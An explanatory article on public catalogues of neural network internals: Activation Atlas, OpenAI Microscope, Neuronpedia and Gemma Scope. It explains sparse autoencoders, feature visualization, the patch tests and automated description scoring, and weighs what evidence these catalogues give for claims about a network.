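# Feature atlases and browsable catalogues of neural network internals as research outputs

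## What a catalogue of network internals is

A catalogue of network internals is a systematic public collection of entries that each record what one part of an artificial neural network responds to. Activation Atlas and OpenAI Microscope cover image classifiers, while Neuronpedia and the Gemma Scope suites cover language models. Most people who build and use these collections work in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

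OpenAI explained the purpose of its Microscope collection with an example from the image classifier InceptionV1. A researcher might propose that unit 4c:447 is a car detector, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). Each unit has a page with a fixed address, so a colleague at another institution can open all three and judge the proposal. The proposal combines three claims: that pictures of cars activate the unit, that "car detector" describes it fairly, and that the wheel and window detectors feed it. The images on a page are much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others.

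### Neurons, directions and features

InceptionV1 takes an image and assigns it one of 1,000 labels, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan". It does this in about ten layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before it. Each layer consists of hundreds of neurons, which are computing units that each output a single number, called an activation, for a given input. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives the examples of a neuron that responds to a dog's ear and another, in an earlier layer, that responds to a high-contrast vertical line. Nobody assigned the neurons these roles. InceptionV1 was trained to classify images, and *Curve Detectors* describes it as surprising that meaningful neurons form without any explicit incentive.

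The activations of all n neurons in a layer, listed in order, form an activation vector, a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. A single neuron corresponds to the direction in which only that neuron has a nonzero weight. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, usually as a direction. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features in this sense are the fundamental units of neural networks, and labelled the proposal speculative.

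The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* and wrote the paper with the third in mind. Under that definition, a feature is roughly a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. Nobody has built such a network, so no one can check a catalogue entry against the definition directly.

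A list of neurons is not a list of features, because some neurons respond to several unrelated features. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these do not share some subtle property, because an image optimised to excite the neuron contains recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They call such neurons polysemantic. Connections between polysemantic neurons are hard to trace. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

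The car detector suggests one reason why polysemantic neurons exist. In layer 4c the network has a fairly pure car neuron, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They hypothesize that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a faint version of others. When features are sparse, with each absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere, and later steps can filter out the small errors.

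Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The model kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were sparse. They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

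Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. A layer with two neurons could store two features along its diagonals, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws this distinction and cites Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

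### The sparse autoencoder

To look for overlapping directions, most makers of language-model catalogues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the activation vectors of the network under study as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it in two lines:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

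x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector of n numbers. The encoder, W_enc and b_enc, turns it into a much longer list f(x) of M numbers, and the function σ sets most of those to zero. In the first SAEs for language models σ was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; the Gemma Scope suites use a variant, JumpReLU, that also removes small positive ones. Each of the M entries is a latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results (plus a constant, b_dec) to give x̂, an approximation of x. Training lowers the loss

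L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second counts the active latents, and λ sets the price of each active latent.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose outputs may be negative, and the network stores three features in it along directions 120 degrees apart: cars at (1, 0), dogs at (−0.5, 0.87) and boats at (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE with three latents uses these directions as both its encoder and decoder weights, with no biases and a ReLU for σ. An input with a car at strength 2 gives x = (2, 0). The encoder computes (2, −1, −1), the ReLU turns this into (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). The error is zero and one latent is active. The first neuron alone would be harder to interpret, because its output changes for cars, dogs and boats.

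The scheme works well only when the features don't appear together. If a car and a dog both appear at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder and ReLU give (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half the correct value, for a squared error of 0.25.

The same example shows why a latent may fail to match a feature. Suppose cars and dogs appear only together, and at equal strength, in the SAE's training data. A dictionary of two latents, one along (0.5, 0.87) and one for boats, then reconstructs every car-and-dog or boat activation exactly with one latent. It has a lower loss than the dictionary of three. Yet the network may still store cars and dogs along separate directions, and its later layers may read them separately. If so, the SAE's "car with dog" latent doesn't match any single feature of the network.

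For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for what the tool has learned and "feature" for what the network is supposed to represent. They note that earlier papers normally used "feature" for both. Neuronpedia's home page still combines the terms as "latents/features". A catalogue's count of features is usually a count of latents.

### Four kinds of catalogue

Catalogues differ in what they treat as one entry. In a map of activations, each entry is a region of activation space. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) arranges activation vectors from one million images on a grid, averages those in the same cell, and shows a picture for each cell along with the label that the cell most supports. The cells don't correspond to identifiable parts of the network, and a different sample of images would give a different map.

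A library of neurons has one entry per unit. Microscope is the standard example. The network's architecture determines the list of entries, so two people who catalogue the same network will at least agree on what there is to catalogue.

A browser of latents lacks that advantage because its entries belong to a particular SAE, and a second SAE on the same layer produces a second list. One site can hold both kinds of entry. Neuronpedia's home page offers a search over 50 million latents and other vectors, and its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million ordinary neurons from 10 models.

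The fourth kind is a set of trained SAE weights, released without pages to browse, from which others can build pages. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, it includes SAEs of several widths, from about 16,000 latents to about one million. Because the trainer chooses the width, the number of entries in such a catalogue is weak evidence of how many features the network has. Alibaba Cloud describes a similar release, Qwen-Scope, with 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen models, and Neuronpedia has since built browsable pages using weights from it.

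The four kinds arrived roughly in this order. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* displayed units of one network layer by layer, from textures to billiard balls and dogs on leashes. Activation Atlas followed on March 6, 2019, *Zoom In* on March 10, 2020, and Microscope in April 2020 (InfoQ, 2020). *Toy Models of Superposition* came out in September 2022. The first SAE papers on language models date from 2023, as does Neuronpedia according to its own citation entry. Neuronpedia opened its programming interface in March 2024, and Gemma Scope followed later that year with more than 400 SAEs containing over 30 million latents. Neuronpedia became open source on March 31, 2025, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on December 19. In 2026 catalogues extended to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between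 words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented a viewer for them on May 4. On June 9, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia users could browse more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### What an entry may claim

Whoever publishes or cites an entry can mean more or less by it. From weak to strong, the claims are:

1. These examples activate this unit.
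2. This description fits the unit.
3. The network uses the unit in the way the description implies.
4. The list of units is complete.

Anyone with the network can easily check which examples activate a neuron by running them again. This evidence is narrow, though, because the examples come from one dataset and a page usually shows those that activate the neuron most strongly. The page for a neuron that mostly detects dogs but also carries part of the car feature may well show only dogs.

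A description goes beyond the examples because it predicts how the unit will respond to untested inputs. Latent 24299 in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has two machine-written descriptions on Neuronpedia. One is "references to high density or concentration" and the other is "references to population density and its implications". Only the first implies that the latent will respond to a sentence about dense fog. Some catalogues state a criterion for assigning a label, which helps, though the threshold can be low. In a list that MIT CSAIL hosts, 101 of the 384 units in one layer receive one of 38 labels. A unit receives a label if the image area where it is active and the area that shows the concept overlap by at least 4% of their combined area. Unit 26 is labelled "building" with an overlap of 4%.

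Top examples cannot show whether the network uses a feature, because that is a causal question. The best evidence so far for any entry concerns the curve detectors of InceptionV1, a family of neurons that each respond to curves in one orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments. Images optimised to excite the neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. Artificial curves also excite them as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector stopped responding as the next started. The remaining three arguments come from the weights. The connections into the neurons show a method for detecting curves, later neurons that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output, and a version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. The researchers acknowledge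 that some rare second stimulus might also excite these neurons.

Few entries have been tested in that way, and whether a model uses a given latent is still an open research question. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner study whether a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it can steer the model. Steering means changing the model's behaviour by adding the latent's direction to the activations. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes in that series like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Successful steering would show that a latent affects the output, but the latent's description could still be wrong.

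Completeness is the hardest claim for a catalogue to support, and there is direct evidence that neuron libraries are incomplete. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1, which were already among the most closely studied layers of any network, and found additional curve detectors that can't be seen by examining neurons one at a time. Microscope has no pages for these features, even though it covers every neuron in those layers. Latent browsers may come closer to completeness, but they can be redundant as well as incomplete. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of their 30 million latents likely overlap, and that the field has no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE.

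The first three claims have good support for curve detectors, but it took a group of specialists and a series of articles to assemble that evidence for one small family of neurons. Catalogues now hold tens of millions of entries. Whether they count as scientific results depends on which of the four claims have been shown, and for what share of the entries.

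## Activation Atlas and OpenAI Microscope

Activation Atlas and Microscope both depend on feature visualization, a technique that generates an image to show what a unit responds to. Researchers start with random noise and measure how strongly it activates the unit. They then calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the activation, make those changes, and repeat the process many times. In symbols, they look for

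x* = arg max a(x)

where x is an image and a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons to every patch of an image. Each neuron therefore produces a grid of activations for each image, which researchers call a channel. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), the optimization can target a single neuron, a channel (by adding up its activations at all positions), or an entire layer. DeepDream, a 2015 program known for filling photographs with hallucinated shapes, targeted whole layers.

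Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that the plain procedure produces noisy pictures. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as requiring the image to still excite the unit after small shifts and rotations. These constraints make the pictures easier to recognise, but they also make them partly reflect the researchers' choices.

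### How an atlas is made

A picture of one neuron shows what excites that neuron alone, whereas InceptionV1 mostly uses neurons in combination. There are far too many possible combinations to display. Google Research, working with OpenAI, therefore visualized combinations that occur when the network processes real images. The method has six steps:

1. Run one million random images from ImageNet, the collection that InceptionV1 learned from, through the network up to a chosen layer.
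2. From each image, take the activation vector at one random position away from the edges. Each vector may have 512 numbers.
3. Place the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that reduces data to two dimensions while keeping many similar vectors close together.
4. Draw a grid over the map and average the original vectors in each cell.
5. Generate an image for each average by feature visualization.
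6. Label each cell with the class that it most supports.

Step 5 needs an objective for a whole vector instead of one neuron. Let v be the cell's average and h the activation vector that the image under construction produces. The usual objective is the dot product h · v, which grows when h points the same way as v but also when h simply gets longer. To give more weight to direction, the researchers multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v:

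(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Suppose v = (1, 0), one candidate image produces h = (10, 10), and another produces h = (8, 0). The plain dot product favours the first image by 10 to 8, even though it also activates a second neuron that has no part in v. With n = 2, the first image scores 5 and the second still scores 8. The researchers also found that rescaling the activation space to even out its spread in different directions helped, though they did not fully understand why.

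The label in step 6 comes from an attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector contributed to the network's score for a class. For class c the formula is

h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The logit is the network's raw score for the class, before it converts scores into probabilities. The gradient ∇ₕ logit_c lists, for each neuron, how fast that score would rise if the neuron's activation increased. If h is (2, 1) and the gradient for "sandbar" is (0.5, −0.3), the attribution is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. The researchers averaged the attributions of all vectors in a cell and printed the class with the highest average.

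This calculation is most reliable in mixed5b, the last of the nine main layers, because the logits depend linearly on its activations. In earlier layers, it is a linear approximation of all the later computation. In the earliest layers, the attributions are so small that the top label is fairly arbitrary.

A label can also differ from what the picture shows. In mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, some pictures of water have labels such as "starfish" and "stingray" although no animal is visible. The label means that water counts as evidence for a starfish, so reading such a cell as a starfish detector would be a mistake.

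The mixed4c atlas has animal heads in one corner. Below them are fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and open water. Text and people are on the other side. Atlases of different layers show how these concepts develop. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, but a single region combines them in mixed5b. The researchers also traced paths across the map, such as one along which the number of fruits in the picture grows. They cautioned that although such a path is smooth on the flat map, they did not know what it looks like in the original space.

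### The patch test

To compare two classes, the researchers made an atlas from the activation vectors that contribute strongly to either one. A vector's horizontal position shows how much more it contributes to one class than to the other, and t-SNE, another algorithm for reducing dimensions, groups similar vectors vertically. In the atlas for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture looked like a baseball. The researchers suspected that the network uses the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

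If that is right, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to label it "great white shark". A small baseball did change the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

An atlas for "snorkel" and "scuba diver" led to a similar finding. The scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic that supported "steam locomotive" more strongly than any other class. The network seemed to use its locomotive detectors to find air tanks.

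Comparing "frying pan" with "wok" exposed a different kind of error. Noodles counted as evidence for "wok", although they don't look like one. The researchers suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. OpenAI found this case particularly interesting because the network relied on something correlated with the right answer but not causally related to it, and compared it to errors that lead to unfair or biased decisions.

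The researchers then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the class they wanted the network to misclassify. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. When the researchers could also choose the most effective size and which of the four corners to use, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. Success rates varied widely between patches, and OpenAI reports 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some others. The researchers compared each patch with a patch of random noise, because any patch might change the label just by covering the original object.

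This is good evidence that an atlas can help people find real weaknesses in a network. The researchers did not know to look for these patches before they used the atlas, and each guess could have failed. It is much weaker evidence that atlases are generally accurate. The researchers report that many class comparisons yield no such patch, that some pictures have no effect when pasted in, and that they tested only one model. The success rate covers only ten patches that they selected, so it doesn't show how often a guess based on an atlas will be right.

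The test also doesn't establish the mechanism, because the researchers changed the image and not the network's activations. They showed that a baseball pushes the network towards "great white shark", but the baseball might do this through something other than the detector in the atlas. Suppressing that detector's direction while the baseball is in the picture would help show whether the detector is responsible.

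The researchers acknowledged that computer-optimized adversarial patches fool networks far more reliably than their own. They considered their patches interesting because people had designed them from an understanding of the model.

### Limits of the method

An atlas shows only activations that occur in its sample. A network's response to X-rays will not appear in an atlas made from holiday photographs, so the images must resemble those the researcher cares about. The sample must also be large enough, though 100,000 activations were often sufficient.

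The map also depends on the projection settings, and UMAP and t-SNE can produce different maps from the same vectors. The size of the grid cells matters too, much like the width of the bars in a histogram. If the cells are too large, averaging can hide a feature. The researchers tried grouping the vectors with clustering algorithms such as k-means instead, but they kept the grid because the clustered pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable" and because a grid makes it possible to zoom. These are sensible reasons to use a grid for display, but they don't establish that it divides activation space more accurately than clustering does.

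An atlas also loses compositional structure. A layer can produce an enormous number of activation vectors by combining a few hundred neurons in different amounts. The atlas shows some of these combinations but not the rules that produce them, so it does little to help predict the response to a new combination.

Readers also can't easily follow a concept from one atlas to another, because similar features appear at unrelated places in the atlases of different layers or models. The researchers wrote that it is hard to learn anything by looking at the atlases of two slightly different models, and that atlases were therefore inadequate for helping people improve a model step by step. This is a serious defect in a catalogue, since two research groups can't easily tell whether their atlases agree. An atlas is therefore better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to recording results.

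### OpenAI Microscope

Microscope avoids this problem because its entries are the network's own units. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Microscope*, compares the networks to the "model organisms" that biologists study in detail. The first release covered every significant layer and neuron of a small set of image classifiers, including AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet winner), InceptionV1 (the 2014 winner) and a version of ResNet.

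The announcement gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reports nine, while The Next Web (2020) and InfoQ report eight. Eight has more support, though the reporters may have taken their figures from the announcement.

A visitor to OpenAI Microscope chose a location in a network and a technique for viewing it. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists four techniques. Feature visualization and DeepDream both generated images. Dataset examples were the parts of training images that excited a unit most. Synthetic tuning curves, an idea from neuroscience, plotted a unit's response to a series of artificial test patterns. The curves are valuable because they can also show weak responses and patterns that a unit doesn't respond to, while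 the other techniques concentrate on what excites it.

OpenAI gave three purposes for the collection:

- **Speed.** Visualizing neurons was already possible with free software, but it was tedious. Microscope reduced the wait from minutes to seconds, which OpenAI said had been essential for discovering unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors.
- **Scrutiny.** Besides letting readers check a claim such as the one about the car detector, a link to each unit prevented confusion over which network an author meant, since five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.
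- **Access.** Visualizing networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. By sharing the images, OpenAI hoped to keep the field open to people without that equipment.

All three purposes concern the effort needed to do research and check it. Microscope could serve them even if some of its images were misleading, as long as users treated the images as evidence to examine and not as established descriptions.

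In 2021 OpenAI added every neuron of a version of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, to Microscope. The new entries included text visualizations, which show what excites a neuron using text instead of an image. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one neuron that responds to a spider, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They believed the model stored this information as a direction or in some more complex form. This is further evidence that a library of neurons is incomplete.

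### Do the images help people?

Borowski and colleagues tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what excites a channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that excited a channel strongly and nine that excited it least, and chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

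In a second experiment, 23 participants were 72% accurate with synthetic images and 91% accurate with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 64% and 73%, respectively. Experts did no better than other people. Participants did not do significantly better on channels chosen for their clear visualizations than on random ones, which reduces the concern that published examples make the method look better than it is.

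The visualizations therefore contain information about how a network responds to photographs, though less than the photographs do. The design probably overstates how well both visualizations and photographs work in ordinary use, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses. It might also favour photographs, since the questions also used photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to understand its behaviour on natural images.

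The single-image result matters most for Activation Atlas, which shows one synthetic picture per cell. The 64% figure doesn't apply directly to the atlas, because each cell represents an average of activation vectors, not a channel. Still, it is a good reason to look at the source photographs behind a cell before trusting its picture.

However, synthetic images could also help isolate what a unit responds to. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face, whereas an optimized image could contain only eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this advantage by covering parts of photographs. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square over a different area. One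 square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned each to one kind of reference image. The results were:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 66–67% |

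The alternatives included a mixture of synthetic images and photographs, as well as photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Participants would have scored about 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

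The experiment does not support the idea that synthetic images show causes better than photographs do. Photographs also helped little, adding only about seven points to what people could guess without help. Covering a square is a crude intervention, because a square of fixed size may miss part of the important area or hide other things too. Some units were also much easier than others. A finer test might reveal an advantage for some of them, but anyone who claims that a visualization isolates a cause should now have to demonstrate it.

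### How the images can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can be entirely unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They built a small circuit into InceptionV1 around two existing units: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. They added a classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image produced during feature visualization. Three further units combine these outputs, with k a large constant:

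B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A behaves like the donut unit. A visualization of A therefore shows a donut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that E classifies correctly. The researchers applied the same method to the whole final layer, and by changing D they could make a visualization show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

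A second method needed no classifier. In a ResNet-50 network, the researchers added units that stay inactive on natural images and become active only when activations are unusually high. Feature visualization usually produces such activations because it is designed to maximize them. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

There is no reason to think that the networks in Microscope contained such circuits, and Geirhos and colleagues presented theirs mainly as a proof of concept. Their check of ordinary networks matters more for catalogues. If a visualization of a cat unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The researchers found that the network instead processes visualizations largely along different paths. They concluded that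 feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They also proved that the method can be guaranteed reliable only for a very small set of functions, which excludes networks about which nothing is known in advance.

That conclusion is compatible with the 82% accuracy in the first human experiment. A picture can resemble the photographs that activate a unit, and so help people recognise them, even if the network processes the picture differently from the photographs. Such a picture is a useful clue about what the unit responds to but poor evidence of how the network computes the response. Geirhos and colleagues still regard visualizations as useful for studying individual parts of a network. The case for the curve detectors was convincing because several other kinds of evidence agreed with the pictures.

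Later work on vision models still uses feature visualization alongside other evidence. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton combined it with dataset examples to study sparse autoencoder latents, and used artificial curves to test the curve detectors among them. To avoid being misled by the strongest examples, Gorton divided each latent's activations into ten equal intervals from zero to the maximum and sampled images at random from each.

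## How a feature page for a language model is made and tested

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons produces one activation per token. A feature page for a language model therefore shows text excerpts instead of the images that Microscope showed, and highlights the tokens that activate the neuron or latent. Two collections set the format of these pages. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope gave each neuron in a range of language models a page with the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's 2023 browser for *Towards Monosemanticity* covered SAE latents, and its pages also included examples from lower activation ranges and the output tokens that each latent promotes. Neuronpedia's pages use much the same format.

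### Building one page

Neuronpedia has a page for latent 25956 in an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model from the research group EleutherAI. It makes a useful example because its panels don't fit together well. Making such a page takes six steps:

1. Run a corpus through the model and record the latent's activation at every token. Neuronpedia used 32,768 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens, from a large text collection called the Pile.
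2. Keep the excerpts with the highest activations.
3. Sample more excerpts from lower bands of activation.
4. Calculate the activation density, which is the share of tokens at which the latent is active. Here it is 3.285%.
5. List the output tokens that the latent's direction promotes and suppresses most.
6. Give some of the excerpts to a language model and ask for a short description. For this latent, GPT-4o mini wrote "information related to funding and support efforts for a research initiative", and added a phrase about community engagement and partnerships.

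Samples from lower bands show whether a latent's weaker activations have the same cause as its strongest ones. A latent might, for example, respond strongly to grant announcements and weakly to all formal prose. In a 2026 copy of the page for latent 25956, the example panel shows only the message "No Known Activations", so a reader has no text to compare with the description. The message can't be literally true, because a density of 3.285% means the latent was active at about 138,000 tokens.

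Latent 25956 is active on about one token in 30, which is a reason to doubt its description, because research funding is unlikely to account for that much of a general corpus. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of contexts activate a given SAE latent. The density doesn't show what else latent 25956 responds to.

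The list of promoted tokens usually comes from a short calculation:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the latent's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest entries in w are the tokens that the latent would promote if its direction passed straight to the output. For latent 25956, these are one unusual character and a series of spaces and line breaks, which have no obvious connection to funding. The description could still be right, because the calculation ignores everything that later layers do. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that descriptions written from such lists capture a latent's effect less well in early layers than in late ones.

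Another panel lists the neurons that contribute most to the latent's direction. The top neuron contributes only 0.7% of the total weight, so someone examining neurons one at a time would probably not notice this latent.

Most people will read the description first, but the page shows no score for it. Neuronpedia calls the method that produced it *oai_token-act-pair*, which is OpenAI's 2023 method with support for newer models. OpenAI's researchers had also designed a way to score descriptions.

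### Scoring a description by simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, they ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 that excited each neuron most to generate its description. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations s:

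r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Suppose the description is "words about money" and the text has five tokens:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| bank | 6 | 4 |
| raised | 0 | 2 |
| our | 0 | 0 |
| rent | 4 | 4 |

Both columns have a mean of 2. The differences from the mean are (−2, 4, −2, −2, 2) for the real activations and (−2, 2, 0, −2, 2) for the predicted ones. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives 20. The sums of squares are 32 and 16, so the score is 20/√(32 × 16), or about 0.88.

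A correlation measures whether two lists rise and fall together, so doubling every prediction would leave the score at 0.88. A description can also score well while missing one of the two active tokens. If the description were "the word 'bank'" and the simulator predicted activity only on that word, the score would still be 0.79.

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, and lower scores in deeper layers and larger models.

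Neurons may have been part of the problem, since many may be polysemantic and so have no short description. When the OpenAI researchers searched layer 10 for directions that would score well, the average score rose to 0.718. This is consistent with that explanation, although the figure is inflated because the researchers chose the directions for their scores.

The researchers also used a causal test, which they considered the better standard. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the model ran, and measured how much the model's output changed. A perfect description would leave the output unchanged. This test took too much computation to run on every neuron, so they mostly relied on the correlation and checked that it was a reasonable substitute.

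In August 2023, OpenAI found that it had produced the published data by running the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. In GPT-2 Small, half of the recorded activations were off by 0.009 or less, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. Errors of this size probably changed few descriptions, but anyone who reruns the model with the original function will get slightly different activations from those in the catalogue.

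### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for millions of latents. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They argued that a description should mainly distinguish the contexts that activate a latent from those that don't, because most latents are inactive at almost every token.

In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which of several excerpts activate the latent. EleutherAI's version draws five activating excerpts from each tenth of the activation distribution and twenty random excerpts that don't activate the latent. The scorer receives them in mixed groups of five. Because the test includes weak activations, a description that fits only the strongest examples scores lower.

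In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. Suppose a latent is active on "the", but only in legal documents, and its description is "the word 'the'". The description will do well in fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but badly in detection because most ordinary excerpts also contain "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

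They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 excerpts, and compared these ratings with the automatic scores. The costs below assume that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, does the scoring with 100 excerpts per latent:

| Test | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (cheaper version) | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
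| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

Fuzzing agrees best with human ratings and costs about a fifth as much as simulation. The comparison used only 81 descriptions, so the differences between the correlations are less certain than the difference in cost. An even cheaper method, which uses a small model to measure how similar each excerpt is to the description, had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.

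Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million descriptions would cost $200, while testing them with detection scores would cost almost $6,000. This gives catalogue makers an incentive to publish descriptions without scores.

The scores distinguish useful descriptions from empty ones. For one latent, the description "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 and 0.88 on the two tests. Another latent's description, which began by listing proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68 and 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons. However, a good score alone doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*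 that such metrics often fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

### The effect of the corpus

A feature page depends on the text chosen to run through the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The sentences that activate it most strongly may share an obvious theme in one corpus and a different theme in another. The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. Linear combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so SAE directions may show it too.

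Building the page from several corpora is an obvious way to check whether the description depends on the choice of text. Paulo and colleagues found that average scores changed little when they used a different corpus from the SAE's training data. This suggests that descriptions generally hold across corpora, but the apparent meaning of individual latents could still change without much effect on the average.

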